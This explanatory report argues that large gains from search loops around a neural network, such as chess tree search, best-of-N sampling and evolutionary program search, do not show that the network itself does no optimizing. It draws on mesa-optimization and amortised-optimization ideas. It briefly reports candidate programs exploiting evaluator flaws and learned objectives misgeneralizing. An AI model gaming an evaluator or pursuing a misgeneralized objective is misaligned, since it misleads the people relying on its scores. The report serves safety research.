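# Why large gains from explicit iteration do not show that the proposal network is not optimizing

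## What is a proposal network, and what does the inference claim?

In many AI systems, a trained neural network, called the proposal network, proposes answers, and a program written by people searches over them, picks among them or refines them. Chess engines work this way, and so do some systems that write code. The program often improves the results a great deal, but a large improvement is poor evidence that the network does little optimizing of its own. The mistaken inference is that because the program contributes so much, the network must contribute little, and in particular cannot be doing much optimizing. That conclusion would be welcome in AI safety, because people can read a search program line by line but cannot read millions of learned weights that way.

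### A chess engine in two parts

A *proposal network* is a trained network whose output is a candidate answer, or a distribution over candidates, for a surrounding procedure to use. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a small chess engine with such a network, trained from random weights in two and a half days on a single machine with eight graphics processors, following the recipe of DeepMind's AlphaZero. The network takes in a chess position and produces a *policy*, which is a probability for each legal move, and a *value*, which estimates how the game will end. A *forward pass* is one run of the network from input to output, with no program around it. The engine can play on forward passes alone by always making the move with the highest probability.

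The surrounding procedure here is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the position on the board. On each pass it walks down the tree, and at every position $s$ it takes the move $a$ with the highest total of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\max(1,N(s))}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the search's current value estimate for the move, $P(s,a)$ is the move's probability under the network's policy, $N(s)$ and $N(s,a)$ count the visits to the position and to the move, and $c$ is a constant, 1.5 in Braun's engine. The right-hand term is large for moves with a high policy probability and few visits. It shrinks as a move is visited more, so the choice of move depends increasingly on $Q$. When the search reaches a position that is new to the tree, it runs the network once and uses the resulting value estimate to update each $Q$ along the path. Braun gives the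 example of a move that wins a pawn. The policy may rank it first, but once the search finds a dangerous reply, the move's $Q$ falls and the search visits a safer move instead.

Tree search is one kind of *explicit loop*, a programmed procedure around the network that improves its proposals against a stated objective, here the result of the game. The *loop gain* is the score of network plus loop, minus the score of the network alone. Braun measured both in matches against Stockfish 13, a strong engine held to fixed amounts of search:

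| Searches per move | Benchmark Elo | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 1,267 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 1,456 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 1,593 |

Elo is the rating scale used in competitive chess. A 400-point rating lead predicts that the stronger player will score ten game points for every one the opponent scores. Taken literally, the last row means that the full engine would score about 9,600 game points for each one its network scored without search. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero showed the same kind of gap.

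The loop gain doubles between the second row of the table and the last, although the network is the same in every row. A loop gain therefore depends on the search budget. It also depends on the measure, as figures for AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero show. Leela is an open-source engine of the same design as AlphaZero, and it has beaten Stockfish in tournaments with the network described in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026). *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested AlphaZero and an earlier version of Leela with and without 400 searches per move. Search added 566 Elo for Leela and 693 for AlphaZero, which are similar gains. On chess puzzles, search raised the share solved from 88.6% to 99.6% for Leela and from 56.1% to 95.6% for AlphaZero. AlphaZero's gain in percentage points is more than three times Leela's, partly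 because Leela had so little room left below 100%.

Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) describes two ways of testing the network alone. In the policy test, a program runs the network once and plays its top move. In the value test, the program runs the network on the position after each legal move and picks the best. A chess position has roughly thirty legal moves, so the value test is already a small explicit loop, one move deep. Ruoss and colleagues rated Leela at 2,418 on the value test and 2,292 on the policy test. Its loop gain drops from 566 to 440 when measured from the value test instead of the policy test. The policy test is the right baseline for questions about what happens inside a single forward pass.

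Systems outside games have the same structure. In statistics, an inference network makes a first guess at the hidden quantities behind a data set, and gradient steps then adjust the guess to fit that data set better. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to one question, and a checker, such as unit tests or a second model trained to score answers, picks the one to return. In evolutionary program search, a language model rewrites the best programs found so far, an evaluator runs and scores the new versions, and the highest-scoring ones go into the next round.

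### Direct and amortised optimization

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (Millidge, 2022) distinguishes searching for an answer from having learned one. Given a problem $x$, a *direct* optimizer compares candidate answers $y$ and returns the one with the best score, $\arg\max_y S(y,x)$. Tree search is the standard example. An *amortised* optimizer uses parameters $\phi$ that were fitted in training to many problems and their solutions, and it answers a new problem with one evaluation of the learned function, $f_\phi(x)$. Training is also an optimization, but it runs over $\phi$ and finishes before $x$ arrives. The name, borrowed from accounting, reflects that the computation done in training is spread over many later uses.

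The same objective can be optimized directly or by amortisation. A comment under the essay gives the example of a reward model, a network trained to score a language model's answers. One can get high-scoring answers directly by drawing many samples and keeping the best, but this takes a lot of computation each time. One can also amortise the work by training the language model against the reward model until a single sample is good enough. With enough computing time, a direct optimizer can find answers quite unlike anything it produced before, while an amortised one is limited by its training data and by how well the learned function generalises from them.

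Most strong planning systems combine amortised networks with explicit iteration. The amortised policy gives the planner a good starting point, and the amortised value means it doesn't have to follow every line to the end of the game. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that Leela's training also pushes the policy towards the share of visits that tree search gave to each move, so a later network can output in one pass something close to what an earlier one needed hundreds of searches to find.

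The loop is a direct optimizer, but the network may not be purely amortised. It was trained on solutions and answers in one pass, but those facts don't determine what it computes during the pass. In a postscript, Millidge suggests that for some problems the best way to output the right answer may be to solve the problem afresh, and that training may then produce a direct optimizer inside the learned function. Millidge thinks, with little confidence, that current architectures make a powerful one hard to form, because a forward pass has a fixed length and no recurrence or branching. One commenter replies that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs, and that the space of feed-forward networks is large. Strictly, a computation is amortised when training has turned it into a learned mapping from problem to answer that needs no search for the new problem, and whether a given network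 is entirely amortised is an empirical question.

### What counts as optimizing

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known definition of an optimizer in this literature. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for elements that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. The definition therefore depends on a system's internal structure, not its input-output behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained model that meets the definition a mesa-optimizer. They also concede that nobody has a general and precise definition of "optimizer", which makes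 it hard to tell whether a given model is one.

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system by its behaviour, as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting states towards a small set of target states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. A program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent qualifies because it still converges if someone overwrites its current estimate in the middle of a run. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also qualifies, though neither the ball nor the valley contains an objective or compares anything.

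The two definitions can classify the same chess network differently. Against weak opponents, Braun's network without search will presumably win from a great many positions, whatever the opponent tries. The system of player, board and opponent then meets Flint's definition, whether each forward pass compares continuations or applies a large stock of learned rules of thumb.

*Internal optimization* here means computation inside the network that generates or compares candidates and favours those that score well on some objective. This is close to the definition from Hubinger and colleagues, but less strict about how the network represents the objective. Some writers think any such definition is too strict. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* points out that most human action involves no explicit search, and describes a maze-running network that heads for the nearest key. That network does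 no search, but its rule could still lead it to behave badly in a new setting. A network without internal optimization is therefore not necessarily safe. This report still uses the definition because the inference from loop gain is about what the network computes, not whether it is safe.

The choice of definition also determines how much the inference has to prove. Under a behavioural definition, a network that does little to bring about high scores is almost automatically a weak optimizer, so the conclusion is easy to reach but gives no information about mechanism. Evan Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) why mechanism is worth knowing. A model that searches for ways to meet an objective and a model made up of heuristics can produce the same results on the training data, yet they may act very differently in new situations. A loop gain is a difference between two scores, so it describes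 behaviour.

### The inference

Written out, the inference has two steps:

1. The loop gain is large, so the network contributes little.
2. The network contributes little, so it does little optimizing.

For Braun's engine, the inference would start from the fact that search adds 1,593 Elo to a network rated only 1,658 without it. It would conclude that the network plays the lesser role, and therefore that nothing much like a search can be happening inside its forward pass.

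The two steps fail for different reasons, so fixing one would not fix the other. Step 1 treats the final score as the sum of separate contributions from the network and the loop, but the tree search takes every $P$ in its formula, and nearly every value that feeds into $Q$, from the network. Step 2 infers how a part works from how much it adds, but a lookup table can add a great deal without searching, and a short or clumsy search can add very little. Even an exact figure for the network's contribution would therefore not show whether the network searches. Braun's network may well not optimize internally, but the loop gain is a poor reason for thinking so.

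Designers of non-agentic predictors have the most to gain from the conclusion. These systems, such as the Scientist AI of the nonprofit LawZero, are meant to answer questions about the world without pursuing goals in it. If such a system needs search, its designers would want the search to be in code they wrote, where they can read and change the objective, limit the number of steps or turn the search off. Internal optimization would not by itself make the predictor an agent. A commenter on the post *Two senses of "optimizer"* uses "agent" only for an optimizer that searches over its own actions. But the same commenter notes that every search has an objective, and that a wrong one can do harm even without agency if the system's abilities carry over to new situations and the intended goal does not. Hubinger and colleagues gave the designers' hope some support by suggesting that hard-coded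 optimization, such as Monte Carlo tree search, might make learned optimizers less useful because it leaves less of the work to the network. They also warned that when a hard-coded search pursues an objective learned by a network, the training data still do not determine what the network will output in unfamiliar conditions. Their suggestion is about which networks training tends to produce, whereas a loop gain is measured on a network that has already been trained, so it is only indirect evidence for or against the suggestion.

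## Does a large gain from the loop mean the network contributed little?

A large gain from the loop does not by itself show that the network contributed little. Step 1 of the inference relies on the loop gain, which is how much the loop adds to this network. Working out the network's contribution also requires measuring how well the loop does with random proposals.

### The four-cell comparison

A *four-cell comparison* measures random or untrained proposals and the network's proposals, each with and without the loop. Write $v_0$ for the score of random proposals alone, $v_N$ for the network alone, $v_L$ for the loop working on random proposals, and $v_{NL}$ for the network and loop together. The interaction term is

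$$I = v_{NL} - v_N - v_L + v_0$$

$I$ also equals $(v_{NL} - v_N) - (v_L - v_0)$, the loop gain with the trained network minus the loop gain with random proposals. If $I$ is zero, the loop adds the same amount in both cases, and the contributions are *additive*. If $I$ is negative, the contributions are *substitutive*, meaning that the network and loop do overlapping work and together add less than the sum of what each adds alone. If $I$ is positive, they are *complementary*, meaning that each makes the other more useful and together they add more than that sum. The sign of $I$ can depend on the scale of the score.

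Two hypothetical systems show how much the unmeasured cell matters. In both, the network alone solves 20% of problems and the network with the loop solves 90%.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Random proposals, no loop | 0% | 0% |
| Network, no loop | 20% | 20% |
| Random proposals with loop | 10% | 85% |
| Network with loop | 90% | 90% |
| Loop gain (points) | 70 | 70 |
| What the network adds to the loop (points) | 80 | 5 |
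| Interaction (points) | +60 | −15 |

The network adds 80 points to the loop's score in System A and 5 in System B. The two systems differ in only one of the four measured scores, the loop's score with random proposals.

Systems like these are easy to build. One example close to System A is best-of-N sampling with ten tries and a perfect checker, on problems where a random answer is right 1% of the time and the network's answer is right 20% of the time. If the tries are independent and the problems equally hard, the loop finds a right answer in $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 10%, of cases with random answers, and in $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%, with the network's. Ten tries help little when only 1% of answers are right, and they help much more with the network because it makes right answers more common.

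For something close to System B, suppose the answer to each problem is one of 100 codes and the loop has time to try 85 of them. If it picks codes at random, it succeeds 85% of the time. If it first tries the guess of a network that is right 20% of the time, and then tries 84 of the remaining codes, it succeeds about 88% of the time. The network is as accurate as before, but the loop would have found most of the network's right answers without it.

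The network scores 20% alone and 90% with the loop, but these figures don't determine the loop's score with random proposals. That score could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the network could add anything from 90 points to minus 10 to the loop's score. Its contribution is negative when it steers the loop away from answers the loop would have found from random starting points. Step 1 would be sound if contributions were always additive. The loop would then score 70% with random proposals, the network would add 20 points with or without the loop, and a large loop gain would mean a small contribution from the network.

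### Splitting the credit

People often want a single figure for each part's share. The best-known rule for this is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a coalition's winnings among its members. A part's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when it joins the system, taken over every order in which the parts could join.

In System A, if the loop is added first, it raises the score from 0 to 10, and the network then raises it from 10 to 90. If the network is added first, it raises the score from 0 to 20, and the loop then raises it from 20 to 90. The loop's share is the average of 10 and 70, which is 40 points, and the network's is the average of 80 and 20, which is 50. The network's share is therefore larger, even though the loop gain is 70 of the 90 points. In System B, the same calculation gives the loop 77.5 points and the network 12.5. With only two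 parts, the difference between their Shapley shares always equals the difference between $v_N$ and $v_L$, so the loop gain alone isn't enough to determine which share is larger.

Shapley showed that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, for example that the shares add up to the total and that interchangeable parts get equal shares. That makes it a good convention. In System A, the loop alone adds 10 points, the network alone adds 20, and the other 60 appear only when both are present. The Shapley value gives each part half of those 60 points, but nothing about the system requires an equal split.

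Practical questions often need a different number. Someone deciding whether to run the loop, given the network, needs to know that it adds 70 points, while someone deciding whether to train the network, given the loop, needs to know that it adds 80. Both figures are correct, and they sum to 150 in a system that scores 90 because each includes the whole interaction between the network and the loop.

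The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the same argument in 1974 about attempts to divide the causes of a trait between genes and environment. If two people build a wall by laying bricks, we can count the bricks each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out how much of the wall each built by comparing the amounts of mortar and brick.

### AlphaGo Zero's missing cell

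AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned Go entirely from games against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated the full program at 5,185 Elo with five seconds of thinking time per move, and the raw network, playing without search, at 3,055. By the standard Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means the full program would score about 211,000 game points for each one the raw network scored. Nobody could check that ratio in a direct match of reasonable length. The tournament behind the ratings also included several programs of intermediate strength.

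The raw network was a strong player, although it was much weaker than the full program. Its rating was only 89 points below that of AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 using a tree search that ran on 176 graphics processors. That gap implies that the raw network would win about 37% of its games against AlphaGo Fan.

The two ratings are for the network with and without search. To judge the network's contribution, we would also need a rating for the same search with an untrained network. Silver and colleagues' account of training gives a rough idea of that rating. The program began with random weights and chose its self-play moves with a search of 1,600 simulations, and they describe its initial behaviour as completely random. This is unsurprising, because the search, like the one in Braun's engine, takes its evaluations from the network, and if those are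 noise, it has almost no basis for comparing moves.

If search adds next to nothing to an untrained network and 2,130 Elo to the trained one, the two are strongly complementary. The trained network alone is also a far better player than the search with an untrained network, so the network's Shapley share is the larger one. (The search contributed during training as well, since the network learned to imitate its choices.)

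Silver and colleagues also trained four networks on one fixed set of games and combined each with the same search, the one used in AlphaGo Zero. Replacing the older convolutional architecture with a residual one, in which layers add corrections to a running signal, raised playing strength by more than 600 Elo. Merging the separate policy and value networks into one added about another 600.

The missing rating also depends on what replaces the network. Earlier versions of AlphaGo judged positions partly by rollouts, quick simulated games played to the end. Even random rollouts give some information about who is winning, so a search that used them should beat one that relies on an untrained network. The trained network would therefore seem to add less if it were compared with rollouts. Any claim about what the network adds to a loop needs to specify the replacement.

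### Changing the proposals under a fixed loop

Program search offers more varied evidence because researchers can swap either the language model or the loop. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) comes close to a full four-cell comparison. It compares programs from an error-guided search, which stands in for the network, with programs drawn uniformly at random from the same space of valid programs. The median program in each pool shows how good a typical proposal is without selection, and the best program shows how good a proposal selection can find in that pool.

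| | Random programs | Guided programs | Added by guidance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median program (no selection) | 17.5% | 65.6% | 48.1 |
| Best program (selection) | 76.6% | 81.6% | 5.0 |

The interaction is −43.1 points, so guidance and selection are substitutive, as in System B. Guidance greatly improves the typical program, but selection requires only one good program, and the random pool contained one too. This result is fragile because only 1 of the 64 random programs reached 70% accuracy, compared with 96 of the 213 guided ones. If the true rate is 1 in 64, a new random pool of the same size would have more than a one-in-three chance of containing no such program. In that case, guidance would add at least 11 points after selection.

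In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 15 language models in the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, including finding short routes through 30 or 60 cities, fitting equations to data and writing rules for packing items into bins. On each task, every model started from the same initial candidates and ran for 30 generations of ten proposals, with the same rule for choosing which candidates to revise. The final results still differed widely between models.

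A model's score without evolution predicted some of that difference. This baseline was the best of twelve samples, so it already included a small loop. How often a generation improved on the best candidate so far explained about twice as much of the variance. On the 60-city task, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral 7B had similar scores before evolution. Gemini then kept finding shorter routes, while Mistral kept finding new routes that were no shorter.

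This predictor is partly circular, because a run that improves often will tend to end with a good result. Zhang and colleagues therefore also ran an intervention. They paired models that had similar scores before evolution but differed in how reliably they improved a candidate, and let the weaker improver write a growing share of the proposals. On the 60-city task and a bin-packing task, performance fell steadily as that share rose. On a prompt-improvement task, the effect was smaller and less consistent. They acknowledge that replacing a model changes more than its skill at refinement, but the results support the view that improving an existing candidate is a distinct skill that the model brings to the loop. Testing the model alone, on answers it writes from scratch, doesn't measure that skill.

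A model's score on its own can be an even worse guide than this. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) describes a loop for solving a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids before and after some transformation, and the solver must apply the same transformation to a new grid. Several copies of a language model describe patterns in the examples, and other copies write programs to carry out the transformation. Ordinary code then runs each program on the examples and ranks the programs by how many examples they get right. In the fullest version, a copy whose program fails can request new descriptions. Moghe and Chin ran two models on the same 99 puzzles.

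| | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no loop | 15.2% | 17.2% |
| Fullest loop | 69.7% | 54.5% |
| Loop gain (points) | 54.5 | 37.4 |

The loop could submit two answers per puzzle and the baseline only one, which slightly inflates both gains. The loop was the same for both models, but the system solved 15 percentage points more puzzles with DeepSeek than with Qwen (95% interval, 7 to 23). DeepSeek had the larger loop gain because it was the better model for this loop, whereas the logic of step 1 would suggest that it contributed less than Qwen did.

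### Changing the loop around a fixed model

The model may contribute a lot even when the gain from the loop is large. Published results seem to conflict on which features of the loop produce that gain.

ShinkaEvolve is an open-source system from Sakana AI for evolutionary program search. It keeps an archive of scored programs, favours parents that score well and have few offspring, and rejects new programs that nearly duplicate old ones. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, tested these features on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Their way of choosing parents beat a greedy version that always revised the best program so far. The greedy version in turn beat a best-of-N version that always revised the initial program and gave the model no feedback.

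*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler loops on nine mathematical problems. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 per problem. The first loop, random sampling, is best-of-N sampling. The second, sequential sampling, also shows the model some earlier programs, chosen at random from those that ran successfully. Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so these counts could change with more runs. But with 50 programs per method, both simple loops also beat it on eight of ten programming-contest problems.

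*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari, September 2026) found a clear average advantage for evolution over independent prompting. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote programs that divide radio capacity among services in a simulated 5G cell, and each method got ten runs of 64 proposals. On a scale where 0% is a simple fixed-threshold rule and 100% is a reference policy that knows the true state of the radio channel, independent prompting reached 16.3% and evolution from scratch reached 32.1%. Results varied widely across runs, with standard deviations of about 15 and 18 points, so some evolved programs were probably worse than some that came from prompting alone.

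These studies conflict less than they seem to. Gideoni and colleagues also found that random sampling did worse than ShinkaEvolve on circle packing, the problem Lange and colleagues used in their test. Random sampling reached a total radius of 2.632, while ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598. Sequential sampling, which doesn't choose parents by their scores, almost closed the gap at 2.63590. The model seems to have needed some earlier attempts to work from, but not ShinkaEvolve's elaborate method of choosing them.

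Random sampling is also a loop that keeps the best result, so when it ties with ShinkaEvolve, the tie is evidence that evolution adds little to plain selection, not that selection adds little to the model. The "prompting alone" baseline in the radio study also included selection, since it kept the best of 64 programs.

Evolution seems to beat plain selection mainly when the feedback contains something the model doesn't already know. Yang and Shi (2026) tested this in *Lineage Is Memory* with 1,750 runs on prompt-writing and program-writing tasks. In half of their main design, each new proposal revised the best candidate so far, which they call parent inheritance. In the other half, each proposal started again from the original candidate. On five tasks where important rules appeared only in the feedback, inheritance raised accuracy by 0.160 to 0.492. On two tasks that the model could solve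 almost completely without feedback, inheritance changed accuracy by −0.002 and +0.010. Yang and Shi point out that they built most of the tasks by withholding rules, which favours a method that collects rules over several rounds. On two public benchmarks, the average effect was smaller, at 0.088.

The other studies fit this pattern reasonably well. In a simpler version of the radio problem, none of 144 programs, each written in one attempt, beat a fixed division of capacity, while an evolved program did. Gideoni and colleagues found that random sampling matched or beat a specialised evolutionary system on only two of ten machine-learning competitions, while sequential sampling did so on six. In both settings, the model seems to have needed information from running earlier programs.

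Differences in budget explain some of the remaining disagreement. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary strategies on five tasks and varied the number of separate starts and the number of revisions after each start. The ranking changed with the budget, and on one task the strategy that did worst with a single start did best with forty. Methods that make the same number of proposals can also use different amounts of text, because a request to revise a program has to include the program. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) therefore argues for giving each method the same amount of text to read and write.

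Yang and Shi also report a result that defenders of step 1 could cite. On three tasks, they replaced the model that wrote the proposals, GPT-4.1 mini, with the larger GPT-4.1. Accuracy didn't clearly improve in any of the five conditions they tested, while parent inheritance, a change to the loop, raised it by 0.380. But both networks were capable language models, so the comparison measures only the effect of upgrading from one to the other. It doesn't measure how much accuracy would fall if random text replaced the model's proposals.

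Some of these systems' performance comes from people rather than from the network or the loop. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing contains expert advice, such as the suggestion that larger circles might go near the centre. With that prompt, it found its best published result in three runs out of three. Gideoni and colleagues found that it did so in one run out of three when the prompt gave minimal advice. On another problem, where lower values are better, every method they tested improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem, every method reached 0.3482, a further improvement almost twenty times as large as the first.

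Part of the measured gain from a loop may also be false. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring candidate will tend to keep candidates that scored well by luck. Gideoni and colleagues saw this when automated methods designed procedures for answering competition mathematics questions. Accuracy was more than ten percentage points lower on a new set of questions than on those used for selection. The new questions were probably harder, but that is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because simple majority voting lost only about five points on them. Selection can also favour programs that exploit a flaw in the evaluator. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* reports that when candidate programs were re-run as a check, a fivefold headline improvement on one task disappeared, and so did the resulting ranking of methods.

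### When one part hides another

Researchers often measure a part's contribution by ablation, which means removing the part from a finished system and recording how far the score falls. If another part can do the same work, the score may hardly fall, even though the removed part was useful.

Moghe and Chin's puzzle solver is a likely example. In the version without requests for new patterns, five copies of the model each write a program. If a program gets at least half of the examples right but not all of them, the copy that wrote it sees the errors and may revise it once. The system then ranks the programs by their results on the examples, merges those that predict the same answer, and submits the top two answers. With all these steps, it solved 57.50% of 400 puzzles. Without revision, it solved 56.75%, and the 95% interval for the 0.75-point drop includes zero.

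Moghe and Chin suggest that revision helps a model to write correct programs more than the ablation indicates, because selection already provides most of the same benefit. If revision repairs one of five programs on a puzzle where another was already right, selection would have submitted the right answer anyway. Revision changes the final result only when it produces a right answer that selection wouldn't otherwise have had. This explanation is plausible, but the ablation doesn't test it, because selection was present in both conditions. A direct test would also compare a single program-writer with and without revision, which would leave nothing to select from.

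Yang and Shi did measure pairs of features within a loop in all four combinations, with both features, each one alone, and neither. One pair was parent inheritance and fuller feedback, where the model sees a summary of all of the current candidate's errors instead of four examples. Another was parent inheritance and a one-sentence instruction to copy every task-specific fact from the feedback into the new prompt. They tested that instruction on a version of Banking77, a benchmark for sorting customers' questions by topic. In this version, the topic names appear only in the feedback.

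| Accuracy | Neither feature | Added feature only | Inheritance only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller feedback (seven tasks) | 0.633 | 0.789 | 0.946 | 0.928 | −0.174 |
| Instruction to copy facts (Banking77) | 0.225 | 0.317 | 0.372 | 0.856 | +0.392 |

Fuller feedback adds 0.156 without inheritance and has no detectable benefit with it. Inheritance serves the same purpose more slowly, because the current candidate keeps the rules the model has already learned, so the next four examples tend to show errors it hasn't yet dealt with. An ablation on the finished system would have made fuller feedback look useless, even though it helps a loop without inheritance a lot.

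By contrast, the instruction to copy facts adds more to accuracy with inheritance (about 0.48) than without it (about 0.09). Without inheritance, the model starts from the same prompt each time and is shown the same four errors, so it can never copy more than four topic names. With inheritance, it keeps the names it has already copied and adds new ones, and the final prompts contained 11.7 of the 12 names on average.

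A network's contribution to a larger system can be hidden in the same way as the contribution of fuller feedback. Removing the network from System B lowers the score by only 5 points, because the loop can find nearly all the same answers from random proposals. Yet the network alone solves 20% of the problems in a single pass.

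## How can a network optimize internally and still leave most of the gain to the loop?

A network can start a search that the loop then finishes. If the score rises mainly in the later steps, the loop accounts for most of the gain, even when the network has done as much searching as the loop. The loop's share also depends on the scale used for the score.

### One solver cut in two

Suppose the task is to find the square root of a number between 1 and 4. The root lies between 1 and 2. The bisection method repeatedly squares the midpoint of the interval, compares the result with the number, and keeps the half that contains the root. For the number 2, the first candidate is 1.5. Its square, 2.25, is too large, so the root lies between 1 and 1.5, and the next candidate is 1.25. Each step halves the width of the interval, and so halves the largest possible error.

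A ten-step bisection can be split between a network and a loop. The network's layers carry out the first five steps and output the interval they reach, and the loop carries out the other five. The error starts at 1, falls to 1/32 after the network, and falls to 1/1024 after the loop. The network optimizes internally by construction, because it generates candidates and tests each one against the target, and it does this for as many steps as the loop does.

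The four-cell comparison gives a different answer on each of three scales. "Loop only" means the loop runs its five steps from the full interval.

| Score | Neither | Network only | Loop only | Both | Loop's share of the improvement | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error removed | 0 | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.999 | 3% | −0.938 |
| Number of halvings (log error) | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 50% | 0 |
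| Success (error below 0.01) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% | +1 |

All three rows describe the same machine, but how the network and the loop combine depends on how error is measured. In absolute error, they are substitutes, because either one alone removes 97% of the error and leaves little for the other to remove. In log error, their contributions add. If success means an error below 0.01, they are complements, because neither succeeds alone.

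The last row also depends on the success threshold. If an error below 0.05 is good enough, the network succeeds alone and the loop gain is zero. If the error has to be below 0.001, the system succeeds only on the tenth step. A network that ran nine of the ten steps would then score zero by itself, and a loop that ran only the last step would account for the whole gain.

The log scale gives the share that matches the amount of work, but only because every step in this example has the same effect on log error. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell which scale, if any, has this property. Elo is also a logarithmic scale, but its zero is arbitrary, so the ratings of Braun's chess engine can't show what percentage of its strength comes from search.

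### Networks made of solver steps

Some real networks are solvers cut to a fixed length. The classic case is LISTA, which Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun introduced in 2010 for a problem called sparse coding. Given a signal $x$ and a matrix $D$ whose columns are building blocks, the task is to find a list of weights $z$, most of them zero, for which the combination $Dz$ is close to $x$. The objective to minimise is

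$$F_x(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Dz\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises a poor match and the second penalises large weights, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. A standard loop for this problem is ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. It starts from $z = 0$ and repeats

$$z^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{ST}\!\left(z^{(t)} - \tfrac{1}{L}D^\top(Dz^{(t)} - x),\ \tfrac{\lambda}{L}\right)$$

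Each step first moves $z$ in the direction that most quickly improves the match. The function $\mathrm{ST}$ then moves every weight towards zero by $\lambda/L$, setting any that would cross zero to zero. The constant $L$, the largest eigenvalue of $D^\top D$, keeps the steps small enough that $F_x$ never rises, so each candidate ISTA produces is at least as good as the one before.

An ISTA step, like a typical neural network layer, consists of matrix multiplications and additions followed by a simple nonlinear function. *Algorithm Unrolling* (2019) explains that running ISTA for a given number of steps is the same as stacking that many layers. *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding* (Ablin, Moreau and colleagues, 2019) gives the weights that make a $T$-layer network output exactly the same vector as $T$ steps of ISTA. In LISTA, training then adjusts those weights. According to *Algorithm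 Unrolling*, the trained network can need about a tenth as many layers as ISTA needs steps.

Ablin and colleagues proved that if a deep LISTA network reaches the minimum of $F_x$ on all inputs, its last layers must correspond to steps of the solver ISTA, and training can choose only their step sizes. This is because a late layer receives answers that are already right and must leave them unchanged, whatever the input. Within this architecture, only an ISTA step that uses the true $D$ does so. The theorem doesn't constrain the early layers or networks with a different architecture.

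In a network like this, the boundary between network and loop is partly a choice of labels. *Unrolled RF Holographic Imaging* (2026) describes a LISTA network that forms images from radio signals, with one learned step size and one learned threshold per layer. Engineers can put the learned values directly into the ISTA loop of their existing software. They could also move layers from the network to the loop one at a time. The final image would stay the same, but with nearly every move the network's own output would get worse and the loop gain would grow.

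LISTA also bears on Millidge's doubt that a forward pass could contain a powerful optimizer. A fixed length limits the number of steps, but it leaves room for an optimizer that takes only a few, and such an optimizer leaves a lot for a loop to do. The evidence is limited because people designed these networks as solvers. *Learned iterative networks* (2025) calls them merely a choice of architecture, which is more about how to compute than what to compute. Whether ordinary training produces anything similar is a separate empirical question.

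### Counting bits in best-of-N

In best-of-N sampling, where the loop only picks from the network's proposals, a large gain from the loop can hide how much the network has already narrowed the options.

A random guess at a nine-digit code is right with probability $10^{-9}$. A network that outputs the first seven digits correctly and guesses the other two is right with probability 0.01. If the loop draws 300 independent proposals from this network and a perfect checker recognises the right one, the chance of success is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. The loop therefore raises the success rate by about 94 percentage points, from 1% to 95%.

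Another way to measure the contributions is in bits, where each doubling of the chance of success counts as one bit. Going from $10^{-9}$ to certainty takes $\log_2 10^9$, or about 30 bits. They divide as follows:

- The network supplies $\log_2(0.01/10^{-9})$, or about 23 bits.
- The loop supplies $\log_2(0.95/0.01)$, or about 6.6 bits.

The loop could not have supplied many more bits. Drawing $N$ proposals multiplies the chance of success by at most $N$, so best-of-N sampling adds at most $\log_2 N$ bits, or 8.2 bits for 300 draws. With random guesses, the same loop would succeed about three times in ten million, and it would need about three billion draws to reach a 95% chance of success.

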